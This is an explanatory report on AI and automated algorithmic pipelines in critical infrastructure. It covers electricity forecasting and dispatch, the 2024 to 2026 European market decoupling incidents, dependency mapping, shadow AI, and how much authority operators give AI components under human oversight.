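# Global algorithmic pipelines and the risks of AI in critical infrastructure

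## What global algorithmic pipelines are

A global algorithmic pipeline is an automated chain of programs in which each program acts on the output of the one before. Organisations in different countries run different parts of the chain. These pipelines schedule power stations, route freight and clear payments. Some end in a physical action, such as stopping a pump, opening a valve or slowing a turbine.

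Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* uses the US definition from a presidential directive, which covers both physical and virtual assets, so the program that schedules a power station can count as well as the station itself. About 80 percent of the owners and operators are private companies. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes, such as industrial controllers, fire control systems and electronic door locks. It is distinct from information technology (IT), which includes a company's email and accounts.

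An AI component is a part of a pipeline whose behaviour comes from training on data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that an engineer wrote. Many pipelines have no AI component, and most of the well-documented failures happened in those.

### From a weather forecast to a power station

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, and some large power stations need hours to start, so someone has to decide a day ahead which stations will run. In Australia's main electricity market, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) does this.

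The chain begins outside AEMO, with companies that sell weather forecasts. According to AEMO's *Load forecasting in pre-dispatch and STPASA*, the operator feeds a demand forecasting system with temperature and humidity, past and live meter readings, forecasts of wind and rooftop solar output, and a calendar of weekends, school holidays and public holidays. The demand forecast then goes into a scheduling program. AEMO's *Pre-dispatch procedure* lists the program's other inputs, chiefly the generators' bids and the limits of the network. The program's output includes results for each scheduled generator. The sequence repeats as delivery comes closer. Akman's *Recent developments in incorporating weather for operational forecasting at AEMO* shows runs a week, a day, an hour and five minutes ahead, which together produce about three million point forecasts a day. Analysts check the day's weather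 risks and possible scenarios, but there are too many forecasts for people to read, so most presumably pass from program to program unseen.

Engineers call the day-ahead version of the scheduling step unit commitment. For each generator *g* and each time *t*, the program chooses an on-off value *u*(*g*,*t*) and an output *p*(*g*,*t*). It looks for the cheapest combination in which the outputs add up to the forecast net load (demand minus wind and solar generation) and no power line exceeds its limit. Closer to delivery, a second program solves the problem again with newer information, starting from the units the first run scheduled. The US grid operator PJM runs such a program in real time. PS-Wiki's *Real Time Energy Market* (2025), quoting PJM's manual, describes it as a search for the least-cost way to balance supply and demand.

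An error in one program can pass through all the others. Suppose the weather company predicts 34 degrees for the next evening, and the demand model uses that to forecast demand of 9,000 megawatts. The scheduling program commits stations that can supply 9,300, which leaves a margin of 300. The temperature then reaches 38 degrees and demand climbs to 9,600. Every program has worked as designed, but the grid is 300 megawatts short because the stations that could have supplied the rest had not been started. Inside each running station, the control system receives a new output target, opens the fuel or steam valves, measures the result and corrects it. It cannot detect that the target is based on a wrong temperature forecast.

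AI is most often used in the forecasting step of this chain. A representative of New York's grid operator told S&P Global (2023) that the company used neural networks in its day-ahead demand forecasts, "whether that is considered to be AI or machine learning". AEMO already had a neural-network demand model in 2016. The University of Wollongong's *Neural Network Model* (2016) judged it too limited to forecast accurately for dispatch without more modern methods. The scheduling step is normally a mathematical optimisation with written constraints, so a single pipeline can contain both learned and conventional parts.

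### The Purdue model and three kinds of AI

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort an industrial company's computers into levels by their distance from the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, gives examples of AI use at each level.

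| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Supplies readings for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | A compact trained model spots anomalies or balances loads |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the systems behind them | A model warns of early signs of equipment trouble |
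| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | A model predicts maintenance needs or advises operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents streamline work; models analyse OT and IT data together |

The AI in the lower levels is mostly predictive. A predictive model takes measurements and returns a number or a category, such as tomorrow's demand or the chance that a bearing will fail. A language model takes text and produces text, usually with some deliberate randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent takes actions through software tools. In generator maintenance, a predictive model might estimate from vibration readings that a part will fail within 30 days, a language model might draft the work order, and an agent might order the part and book the shutdown. A person or another program can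 catch a wrong estimate or a clumsy draft before it has any effect, but an agent's mistake takes effect as soon as the agent acts.

In December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that language models are typically used in levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) described AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid.

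The Purdue model maps a single company, but in a global pipeline data crosses between companies, such as a weather provider, a market operator and a power station, that each have their own hierarchy. If a trading firm uses a language model to help write a generator's bids, the model sits at level 4 and has no connection to any valve, yet the bids enter the dispatch program that sets the turbine's target. The level of an AI component is therefore a poor guide to how much the machinery depends on it, although it is a fair guide to how directly the component touches the machinery. Suppliers add further crossings, since some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises operators to find out how AI vendors reach their data, especially through remote, cloud or offshore access.

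### The "global operating system"

The phrase "global algorithmic pipeline" comes largely from *AI Horizon Scanning*, a white paper by ten members of a working group at IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards. Cortês, Liddle and colleagues (2024) write that the world is building a "global operating system" made up of networks of automated pipelines, which control the movement of goods and services and rely on a continuous flow of information among devices, servers and satellites. They worry about how long such a large distributed system can stay coherent. In their worst case, an algorithmic failure breaks supply chains on a scale that threatens organised society.

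The remedy Cortês and colleagues put first is "algorithmic closure", meaning that a pipeline must connect end to end and "close consistently", especially where it supports critical infrastructure. They state this as a goal but give no test that an assessor could apply. One workable reading is that every output in the chain has a known recipient that can interpret it correctly, and every step has a defined response when its input is late, missing or absurd. In the invented heatwave, the chain would come closer to closure if the scheduling program received the uncertainty of the temperature forecast as well as the forecast, and committed more reserve when the uncertainty was large.

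On the danger of cascades, the white paper cites Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocols that carry data across the internet. It reports that in a January 2024 talk, Cerf warned that cascade failures could affect the coherence of global pipelines. His example was people losing access to their accounts when multi-factor identification, the login method that asks for a second proof of identity, fails, with online banking most at risk. A bank's own computers may be running perfectly, but its customers still cannot get in if the service that confirms who they are has stopped. Cerf was describing a possibility, and the white paper does not estimate how likely it is.

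The white paper carries the name of a standards body, but according to its disclaimer it represents the views of a set of authors and is neither a consensus document nor an IEEE standard. The group exists to write P3395, the *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, which is unfinished. IEEE approved the project in September 2023 and still listed it as a draft in development in October 2026, and the project page shows no approved standard from the group. The project's official scope includes "rogue AI's" among the risks to address, whereas Cortês and colleagues see no threat to human existence from artificial general intelligence, exclude it from the group's work, and want attention on narrow AI models inside critical infrastructure.

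### What an outage without AI can show about AI

The main example Cortês and colleagues give is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update to widely used security software disabled some 8.5 million computers. They concede that no AI component was involved "per se", but ask whether an incident on that scale could really be unrelated to an era of large-scale AI deployment. This argument is weak, because two trends can coincide without sharing a cause, and they name no mechanism by which the spread of AI models let a bad update through. Their three lessons are to forbid single points of failure, manage system privileges and test software before release, all of which would be valid even if AI did not exist.

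The paper's conclusions contain a better argument. Organisations came to depend heavily on a few cloud services, and if they come to depend on AI services in the same way, those services will be single points of failure too. This argument doesn't depend on AI having had any part in the outage, only on AI components coming to occupy a similar position in the chain, which an operator can check.

Several features of the outage do carry over to AI. Many organisations had installed one supplier's product, so one fault reached them all, and a trained model that many grid operators bought from one vendor would expose them in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of far more extreme outcomes, likewise observe that failures may become correlated among institutions that share models or decision pipelines. The update also took effect without anyone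 at each site approving it, as does the output of an AI component that feeds directly into the next program. Cortês and colleagues report that every affected machine needed a person to attend to it, so the repair was much slower than the spread of the fault. A five-minute dispatch cycle leaves little time to contact a vendor, and CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

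Some AI failures arise from learning itself, and the CrowdStrike outage does not help explain them. CrowdStrike's update was defective on the day it shipped, and a trial on a few ordinary machines would probably have exposed it. A forecasting model can pass every trial and still go wrong months later because conditions have moved away from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute, reports in its *Load Forecasting Initiative* that modern demand forecasts are accurate on average but can struggle in extreme events such as the winter storm that hit North America in December 2022. EPRI proposes adding more varied examples to the training data, a fix with no counterpart in the CrowdStrike case. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) go further in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* and argue that AI systems built for statistically predictable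 uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises that exceed their training assumptions. EPRI's finding is consistent with their claim about rare conditions but does not test their claim about cascades.

Errors that are hard to explain also need separate evidence, because engineers traced the CrowdStrike crashes to one update and corrected it. A trained model may contain no faulty line of code to find. CISA expects this opacity to complicate troubleshooting and lengthen recovery, but gives no figures. A model's failures can also be harder to notice. A crashed computer is obvious to its user, but a demand forecast that is six percent too low looks like any other forecast until demand exceeds it that evening.

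The outage is good evidence that a shared, automatic component can fail everywhere at once, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an AI component will fail or how long the repair will take. Sienicki and Sienicki state the general rule that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway.

### Common-mode failure and cascade

A common-mode failure is the failure of several components at once because they share a weakness. For example, a grid operator might run two demand forecasts, each of which fails badly on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the forecasts fail together on one day in ten thousand. But if both use the same weather feed, and that feed causes half of each one's failures, they fail together on about one day in two hundred. That is fifty times as often, although neither forecast is less reliable by itself. The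 operator can reduce this risk by adding a second weather supplier or a backup that works by another method.

A cascade is a failure in one component or service that causes failures in others. Suppose the low forecast leaves the grid short of power and the operator cuts supply to one district. The district's water pumps stop, and an hour later a hospital loses water pressure. The pumps were working properly and share no flaw with the forecasting model. A barrier or reserve along the way would help, such as a standby generator at the pumping station or a full water tower.

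Cortês and colleagues discuss the CrowdStrike outage under the heading of cascade failures, but it began as a common-mode failure: millions of computers received the same faulty update. The cascade came afterwards, when services that relied on those computers stopped. Their advice to forbid single points of failure is sound, but the usual way to follow it is to install a second machine, and one with the same security software would have failed too. Using different systems reduces the risk of common-mode failure but doesn't remove the dependencies that let failures cascade. If a grid operator bought forecasting models from three vendors, the water pumps would still depend on the grid as much as before.

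## Trace the pipeline to the physical service

An operator needs a map of the pipeline to look for shared weaknesses and the routes a cascade might take. The map has to follow the pipeline through other companies, so a power station's diagram of its own computers is not enough.

### Working back from the machinery

The assessor starts with one physical action that would do harm if it came late, went wrong or never happened, such as a turbine raising its output at six in the evening. The assessor asks what signal causes the action and who sends it, then asks the sender the same questions about its own inputs, and so on back through the chain.

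Working backwards from the turbine identifies whatever it depends on, regardless of who owns it. Many companies would find it easier to start from their software inventory, because they already have one, but an inventory includes irrelevant systems such as payroll and omits outside suppliers such as the weather company. A list of the station's AI tools would also miss the language model that a trading firm uses to write bids.

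For each input, the assessor records six things:

- Owner: which company runs this step, and whom can the operator phone at night?
- Country: where are the company and its servers, and whose laws apply to them?
- Software version: what is running now, and when did it last change?
- Deadline: when must the input arrive, and what does the next program do if it comes a minute late?
- Checks: which person or program would reject a wrong value?
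- Fallback: what replaces the input, who starts the replacement, and when did anyone last use it?

A record of an input's deadline can easily omit what happens when the input is late. Staff generally know when it is due, but they may not know whether the next program waits for it, reuses yesterday's value, substitutes a zero or stops. The machinery receives a different instruction in each case.

Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on power, water and telecoms, and that those services are coming to depend on AI. If a demand forecast runs in a data centre on the grid whose demand it predicts, the map contains a loop, and a blackout could cut off the forecast while operators are trying to restore supply. Any step in such a loop therefore needs a fallback from outside the loop.

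The tracing could continue indefinitely, because the weather company relies on satellites and the satellites rely on ground stations. It can reasonably stop where losing an input would not change the physical action before someone could replace that input by hand. If a supplier will not answer, the entry should read "unknown", because a blank looks as if nobody needed to ask. The assessor can then test the map by following one real value through the chain on a particular day and comparing the recorded times with those on the map.

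### What an AI bill of materials adds

An AI component needs more entries than an ordinary program. An AI bill of materials provides them by listing the models, data, software and services that an AI system depends on. If the map lists "demand forecast, version 4.2, hosted in Ireland", the bill of materials would add the years of meter readings in the training data, the weather feeds, any underlying general-purpose model, the software libraries, the cloud service and the date of the last retraining.

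Some of this information can expose a common-mode weakness, such as two rival vendors' forecasts built on the same underlying model. The retraining date matters because a vendor can retrain a model without changing its code, so version 4.2 in May may give different forecasts from version 4.2 in March. The bill only lists components. It doesn't show how accurate the model is, and it can't be more complete than the vendor's knowledge of its own suppliers.

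### AI that nobody approved

A bill of materials covers only the AI that the operator knows about. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Interviewees at 26 of the organisations described it as common, and the other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early on. One interviewee guessed that 80 or 90 percent of people used it.

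Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and help with code. No interviewee knew of an unapproved AI agent or of shadow AI in a safety-critical role, and the researchers found no major incidents. Chatbots are more likely to affect the machinery indirectly, through the code they help write. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that the coding was mostly exploratory, but exploratory scripts can become permanent. For example, an engineer might ask a chatbot for a script that cleans up sensor readings, and a year later a forecasting program might depend on it.

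Other gaps opened when vendors switched on AI features in software that the organisation had already approved. A map would still have listed the program correctly but not shown the change in its function. Administrators could also install whatever tools they liked. At one organisation, staff built their own systems for searching internal documents with a language model, and management found out only when the staff wanted to share them.

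Organisations detected shadow AI mainly with monitoring software that flags sensitive material leaving the network. One had more than 1,300 alerts in a month. These alerts flag a drawing or spreadsheet being sent to a chatbot, but anyone mapping the pipeline also needs to know where the chatbot's answer went. Several interviewees warned that bans push staff onto personal devices, which the employer cannot monitor.

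The evidence is self-reported by senior people, who may not know what happens on the night shift. An assessor will probably learn more by asking the person at each step how they produced yesterday's figures, without threatening to penalize them for the answer, than by asking the IT department which tools it has licensed.

### How Europe's day-ahead market sets schedules

Around noon each day, Europe's Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC) sets the next day's electricity prices and cross-border flows for most of the continent in a single calculation. According to the NEMO Committee's *CACM Annual Report 2025*, published by Europe's power exchanges with its grid operators, the market covers 27 countries, 16 exchanges and 30 grid operators, and handled about 1,900 terawatt-hours of trades in 2025.

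"Coupling" means that the price calculation also assigns capacity on the power lines between countries, so traders bid only for electricity. Before coupling, as the Hungarian exchange HUPX (2025) explains, traders had to reserve capacity on a cross-border line first and then use it to transport the electricity they had bought.

The table traces back from a turbine through this market. The market deadlines come from the SDAC (2025) fallback manual, which took effect on 30 September 2025.

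| Step | Who runs it | Normal deadline, then last possible time | Check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A turbine follows its schedule | Power station | Start of each 15-minute period | Meters and control room | Grid operator calls on reserves |
| Companies send schedules to grid operators | Generators, traders | 14:30, then 15:00 in most areas | Grid operators compare the two sides of each border | Later trading |
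| EUPHEMIA calculates prices and trades | The exchanges jointly | 12:55, then 14:20 | Exchanges and grid operators confirm the results | Every exchange runs its own local or regional auction |
| Exchanges submit their bids | 16 exchanges | 12:00, then 13:00 | Each exchange validates its own bids | The market drops that exchange and goes on without it |
| Grid operators submit line capacities | 30 grid operators | 10:30, then 11:30 | Central system needs valid figures | Separate capacity auctions or later trading |
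| Companies forecast and bid | Generators, retailers, traders | 12:00 | Varies by company | Varies by company |

EUPHEMIA, the program in the middle, is an optimisation program, not a trained model. It chooses an accepted quantity *q*(*i*) for each order *i* to try to maximise the total value of accepted purchases, at the buyers' prices, minus the total cost of accepted sales, at the sellers' prices. Within each price zone, accepted sales minus accepted purchases must equal net exports, and exports must stay within the lines' limits. According to the NEMO Committee, the results are prices, matched trades, scheduled exchanges across borders and a net position for each zone.

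In an invented example with two zones, buyers in the south want 1,000 megawatt-hours for a given hour and will pay almost any price. Southern power stations offer 800 at €80 each and another 300 at €400. The north has plenty to sell at €40, and the line between the zones can carry 300. EUPHEMIA fills the line, takes the remaining 700 from southern stations and sets the southern price at €80. If the calculation omits the line, the south needs 200 of the €400 megawatt-hours. Everyone in a zone pays the same price, so the price of all 1,000 rises to €400, even though no power station has broken down and demand hasn't changed.

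The real problem is much larger and includes about 6,000 "block orders" a day, which let a seller offer several hours of output as a package. After the market moved from hourly to 15-minute trading in September 2025, the program took 5.9 minutes on average to find a first valid solution, and never more than 16.9 of the 30 minutes allowed. With a setting that fixes how the program counts its calculation time, the same inputs gave the same results every time.

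After the exchanges and grid operators confirm the results, each company learns what it has bought and sold. A generating company decides which of its units will supply the power and sends that schedule to its grid operator. The next day, the schedule becomes the target for each turbine's control system.

AI enters the pipeline at the bottom row of the table. A wind farm's operator has to offer tomorrow's output without knowing how hard the wind will blow, and a retailer has to buy for customers whose demand it can only estimate. Trained models can supply both forecasts, as neural networks do for New York's grid operator. Grid operators also need forecasts to work out how much capacity their lines will have. A bidding program may turn a company's forecast into orders without a person reading them. That program may follow fixed rules or contain a trained model.

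An order consists of quantities, prices and conditions, so EUPHEMIA treats a neural network's order like a trader's. The exchanges publish figures by order type, not by how bidders produced the orders, so the share produced by AI is uncertain. Only the bidders can supply that information for the map. EPEX SPOT, one of the larger exchanges, has over 400 members, so a mapper would have to begin with the companies that bid on behalf of the largest power stations.

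### The decoupling of 25 June 2024

EPEX SPOT installed a feature upgrade in its auction system on the morning of 25 June 2024. At 10:08 the system failed and customers could not reach it. Staff switched the new feature off, but customers still struggled to connect. At 11:30 EPEX SPOT alerted OMIE, the Spanish exchange coordinating the market that day. The exchanges agreed to extend the bidding deadline from noon to 12:20, but the fault continued past the new deadline.

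The deadline passed at 13:05, and the market went ahead without EPEX SPOT's bids, which the industry calls a partial decoupling. According to EPEX SPOT's *Information on the Market Incident of 25.6.2024* (2024), the system was responsive again from 13:38.

The official report by SDAC (2024) lists the areas the decoupling affected. In the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Austria and Poland, rival exchanges stayed in the common market and kept all the cross-border capacity, while EPEX SPOT ran separate local auctions. EPEX SPOT's results were published at 15:06, 24 minutes before companies had to submit their schedules. The Nordic and Baltic countries left the common market, including customers of Nord Pool, even though that exchange had no fault. Regional rules require those countries to stay together, so when one Nordic exchange drops out, the others must too. Nord Pool's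 *Day ahead incident update partial decoupling of Core and Nordic/Baltic regions* (2024) gives 20:00 as the deadline for a regional auction, and the results came at 17:40.

A good map would have exposed two of these weaknesses in advance. Comparing its software version entry with the deadline would have shown that an upgrade was going live less than two hours before bids closed. Staged updates are the usual protection against this. The map's fallback entry for the Nordic region would have shown that a fault at EPEX SPOT removes Nord Pool as a fallback too, so a company with accounts at both exchanges had no real backup for trading with the continent.

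The fallback then had problems too. The Joint Allocation Office (JAO) runs "shadow auctions" for lines that the common market can no longer use. These auctions sell line capacity separately from electricity, as was done before coupling. At 12:40 the coordinator sent a warning that omitted Nord Pool's Nordic areas, and a correction followed about ten minutes later. JAO's warning was also incomplete, and the message declaring the decoupling named the wrong lines. JAO received the correct list at 13:16.

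According to SDAC's table of times, JAO published the auction results between 13:27 and 13:59. The exchanges still in the common market had reopened their order books only from 13:10 to 13:25 so that traders could adjust their bids in light of those results. On that timeline, traders there had to finish bidding before the results were out. Elsewhere, SDAC says the results were available at 13:13, which is hard to reconcile with a correct list that arrived three minutes later.

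The auctions sold capacity, but traders scheduled little power over it. On the NorNed cable, they bought at least 425 megawatts of capacity from Norway to the Netherlands for every hour of the next day and scheduled none of it. On NordLink, between Norway and Germany, they bought up to 600 megawatts and never scheduled more than 125. Later trading may have used some of the rest. Grid operators also paid about €990,000 in compensation to holders of long-term rights on three Danish links, while the shadow auctions raised about €83,000.

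JAO has no part in the noon calculation on an ordinary day, so a map of normal operation only would leave it out. The fallback therefore also needs a map of its inputs, owners and deadlines. That map would have shown that JAO depended on a message listing the affected lines, that somebody had to compile the list under pressure, and that the list had to arrive early enough for traders to use the results.

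SDAC's 2025 manual now lists, for each exchange that might drop out, the areas and lines that would drop out with it and the fallback for each line. It also changes some of the rules. The deadline for a partial decoupling moved from 13:05 to 13:00, and capacity on three Danish links that had shadow auctions in 2024 is now left for later trading. According to the NEMO Committee's *Publications* page, a second edition of the manual replaced the first after seven weeks. Every entry in a map therefore needs a date. Even the owners' records can be inconsistent. The NEMO Committee's 2025 report says EUPHEMIA 11.4 went live on 2 April in one place and in September in another.

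### Prices, security and how often it happens

The decoupling was expensive for some buyers. pv magazine's *Germany records highest hourly electricity price in history*, citing the consultancy AleaSoft, reports a German price of €2,325.83 per megawatt-hour for one hour of 26 June. Germany's average for the week was €132.70. The remaining power exchanges kept trading across borders, so the magazine overstates what happened when it says the European market decoupled and halted international exchanges.

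EPEX SPOT reports that its local prices diverged sharply from those in the common market, especially in Germany, Austria and France, and says the lack of cross-border capacity can intensify price peaks. In the invented southern zone, for example, the price rises fivefold when imports disappear from the calculation, even if the physical line is working perfectly.

SDAC found no grid security problems anywhere in Europe. Companies still submitted their schedules on time, and grid operators could balance the system as usual. The disruption affected only prices and paperwork because there was a fallback between the software and the turbines, even though parts of the fallback worked badly.

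Neither SDAC nor EPEX SPOT mentions any AI component in the fault, which began with an ordinary software upgrade. But the incident suggests how an automated bidder could be misled. For about ten minutes, anyone who read the 12:40 warning had an incomplete list of areas. A trader might have noticed that the Nordic areas were missing and phoned the exchange, while an AI agent that acted on the message at once would have bid as if the list were complete.

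According to SDAC, this was the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 daily sessions since February 2014, or roughly one every 20 months. Because that average rests on only six events, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between one every ten months and one every five years, assuming the failures were independent.

The failures are also unevenly spaced. The seventh came only 29 days after the sixth, when a fault at the Czech exchange cut the Czech Republic off from the coupled market, according to the Market Coupling Steering Committee's *MCSC initiated an in-depth investigation of the partial decoupling of SDAC* (2024). The NEMO Committee then recorded none in 2025, although operators twice warned of a possible one. The seven failures by the end of 2025 still average about one every 20 months.

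When staff use a procedure only every 20 months, some of them have never used it, so the "last used" entry in the map can prompt a rehearsal. On 3 June 2026 the exchanges rehearsed a full decoupling, in which the whole common market fails. OKTE's *Summary of SDAC Full decoupling Test (3rd June 2026)* (2026) describes how the Slovak exchange declared the decoupling at 16:00 and then ran a local auction.

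### A slow calculation in Spain

Europe also holds three intraday auctions, which allow adjustments closer to delivery. They use EUPHEMIA too, but have much less tolerance for late inputs. On 15 January 2026, a delay in Spain cancelled the first of the three auctions in 23 countries.

The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, runs a security analysis of the day-ahead results. The Iberian exchange, OMIE, cannot take part in the first intraday auction until it receives that analysis. SIDC OPSCOM (2026), the operations committee for Europe's intraday market, reports that the analysis was running slowly that afternoon. At 14:18 Red Eléctrica told OMIE that it expected to miss the final deadline of 14:55.

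OMIE had until 14:30 to withdraw Spain and Portugal in advance, which would have let the other countries carry on. It rang back to ask for confirmation because the message contained the word "expected" and not "confirmed", but Red Eléctrica could not confirm. Earlier that week, Red Eléctrica had confirmed a delay and OMIE had withdrawn, but the analysis had then arrived in time, at 14:50. This time OMIE stayed in, the analysis did not arrive, and at 15:12 the system automatically dropped every country except Italy and Greece.

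OMIE's own computers had worked correctly throughout. The weakness was in the order of the deadlines. OMIE had to decide at 14:30 whether an input due by 14:55 would be late, so it had to rely on a prediction. A map showing both times together would have made this clear.

If the two countries withdraw, they miss the auction for certain, but if they stay in and the analysis is late, 23 countries miss it. Counting countries alone, withdrawing is better whenever the chance of a late analysis exceeds two in 23, or about nine percent. This comparison is crude because countries trade very different amounts, but when a grid operator says it expects to be late, the chance is surely higher than nine percent.

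The exchanges had warning of this problem, because the same Spanish delay had disrupted the auction for 16 July 2025 (SIDC OPSCOM, 2025) and did so again nine days later. After the second case, Red Eléctrica agreed to tell OMIE before the deadline whether the analysis would arrive, and the parties agreed on a temporary procedure for withdrawing OMIE alone (SIDC OPSCOM, 2025). In January the message came before the deadline, but nobody had settled how sure Red Eléctrica had to be about whether the analysis would arrive.

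OMIE's new instruction, published on 26 January 2026, gives Red Eléctrica a fixed sentence to send by 14:25, stating that the analysis "is not expected" before 14:54, and that expectation is now enough. SIDC OPSCOM also wants to move the withdrawal deadline to 14:40, which would help, but OMIE would still have to decide before the analysis was due.

It also criticises the design of the auctions, in which a local problem cancels the auction nearly everywhere. A year earlier, on 31 January 2025, an unrelated fault had the same result. Altered information in OMIE's database prevented it from assembling its bids, and every country except Italy and Greece lost the first intraday auction (SIDC OPSCOM, 2025). In the day-ahead market, a missing exchange usually decouples only its own area. A map with a column for what happens after each deadline would have revealed the cancellation rule, without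 anyone having to predict which fault would trigger it.

Headline reliability figures can hide this. The NEMO Committee reports a 99.18 percent success rate for intraday auctions in 2025, despite nine outright cancellations and 13 automatic partial decouplings. At three auctions a day, or 1,095 a year, nine failures give that rate, so the partial decouplings appear to count as successes, even those that left only Italy and Greece trading. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to about 98 percent. An assessor who copies a supplier's reliability figure into a map should also record what the supplier counts as a failure.

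SIDC OPSCOM does not mention AI in its account of the Spanish delay. The case still matters to anyone adding an AI component to a chain with fixed deadlines, because a correct answer that arrives late has the same effect as no answer. A model that usually finishes in 10 minutes but occasionally takes 50 needs a deadline entry based on the 50. If its running time is hard to predict, the operator needs a rule for when to stop waiting and someone with the authority to apply it.

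### AI tools that map dependencies

Mapping by hand is slow, and some operators are handing part of the work to AI. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Department of Energy officials say AI is helping them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. Their account, as users of the tools, does not measure how many real dependencies the tools find or how many false ones they produce.

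The two European incidents would make a fair test of a mapping tool. An evaluator could give the tool the market's procedures as they stood before June 2024 and ask what happens if EPEX SPOT cannot submit its bids. A good answer would include the loss of Nord Pool's Nordic customers. A tool that maps dependencies by watching network traffic would probably miss it, because the link is a rule in a regional procedure and no data passes from EPEX SPOT's broken system to Nord Pool's working one. A language model that reads contracts and manuals has a better chance of finding such a rule, but it may also misread one or use an old edition. The owner of each step should confirm any link the tool proposes before an operator relies on it.

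## Decide what the AI may do on its own

Once the map shows which physical actions an AI component can affect, the operator has to decide how much authority to give it. A model that is harmless when it feeds a display can be dangerous when it controls a valve. The decision depends mainly on how much damage an error would do and whether anyone would have time to catch it.

### Five levels of authority

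In a hypothetical waterworks, a trained model estimates how much chlorine the incoming water needs. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can make the water unsafe to drink. The operator can give the model any of five levels of authority.

| Level | What the AI does | What speaks for it | What a person must be able to see and do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Displays an estimate of the water's quality | An error has no effect until someone acts on it | See the sensor readings and their age, and check them with another instrument |
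| Recommends | Suggests 1.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre | Saves the operator a calculation | See the reasons and the likely error, and enter a different dose |
| Acts after approval | Sends the new dose to the controller when the operator clicks "approve" | Faster, with no typing mistakes | See what will change, and have time to refuse |
| Acts unless a person stops it | Displays the planned dose and applies it after ten minutes | Work continues while the operator is busy | Notice the plan, cancel it, and restore the old dose |
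| Acts alone within limits | Adjusts the dose every minute, between 0.8 and 1.5 | Suits changes too fast or too frequent for a person | See the limits and each change, and switch to a conventional controller |

An operator who has to type in a recommended dose may notice that it differs from yesterday's 0.9. One-click approval saves time, but an operator who clicks "approve" forty times a shift may stop reading the recommendations.

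Approval and veto differ most when nobody responds. If the operator is busy with a burst main and doesn't respond, a system that needs approval keeps the old dose, while one that acts unless vetoed changes it. A veto is therefore suitable only where acting without a response is safer than not acting.

Limits work only if something other than the model enforces them. A conventional controller that rejects any dose above 1.5 will still do so when the model fails, a protection that a written instruction to the model can't provide. The limits should also cover how fast the dose may change, since a model could swing between 0.8 and 1.5 every minute and stay within its range. For AI that only provides information, CISA recommends sending data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access back in, so that it can't reach the equipment. CISA also wants the AI's actions logged under a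 separate identity, so that investigators can tell them from an employee's.

A component can have more authority in practice than its official level suggests. AEMO's demand forecasts officially only inform decisions, but a scheduling program acts on them and there are too many forecasts for people to check, so the forecasting model usually acts alone in effect. The assessor should follow the output along the map to the next point where a person could realistically stop it, and set the component's level based on that point.

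The right level of autonomy also depends on how often the model raises a false alarm. Suppose a model checks a turbine every hour for 10,000 hours, and a fault is developing in ten of them. The model catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in one percent of the remaining hours, so only nine of its roughly 109 alarms are real. If the model only alerts an engineer, about 100 unnecessary inspections may be acceptable to catch nine faults, but if it can stop the turbine by itself, it will shut down a healthy machine about 100 times.

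### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) ranks uses of AI on the power grid by how much harm would follow if someone manipulated the model or its data. The researchers, at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, put predictive maintenance lowest, fault location in the moderate-to-high range and autonomous grid control highest. Their criteria include the size and length of a power cut, danger to people, and cost. The ranking is their judgement, and they warn that a use they rate moderate could rate high at a utility that relies on it more.

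The most detailed account of a working system comes from California. Owners of power stations and lines have to ask before they take equipment out of service, and the state's grid operator, CAISO, which coordinates reliability for much of the western US, receives more than 700 requests a day. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time per day of outages. A group of AI agents now reviews more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes. The agents compare the requests with past outages, check their effect on the market and flag anything unusual. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

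Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and he gives no figures for how many dangerous requests the agents miss or how often reviewers overrule them. At a 2026 conference, someone asked a panel that included Khuhro how to test such systems for missed events. The panel's suggestions included comparing the AI with established methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence is weak if reviewers concentrate on the requests the AI has flagged, because the problems it missed are among the others. Reviewers could address this by also checking a random sample of unflagged requests.

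Elsewhere in electricity, most of the AI in regular use gives people information. An April 2026 Deloitte survey of executives at 60 US utilities, described in T&D World's *Deloitte*, found that the most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. Executives have some incentive to overstate their projects' progress. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that in New York, Con Edison uses AI to spot possible equipment problems and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. On 17 September 2026 the state's regulator gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations.

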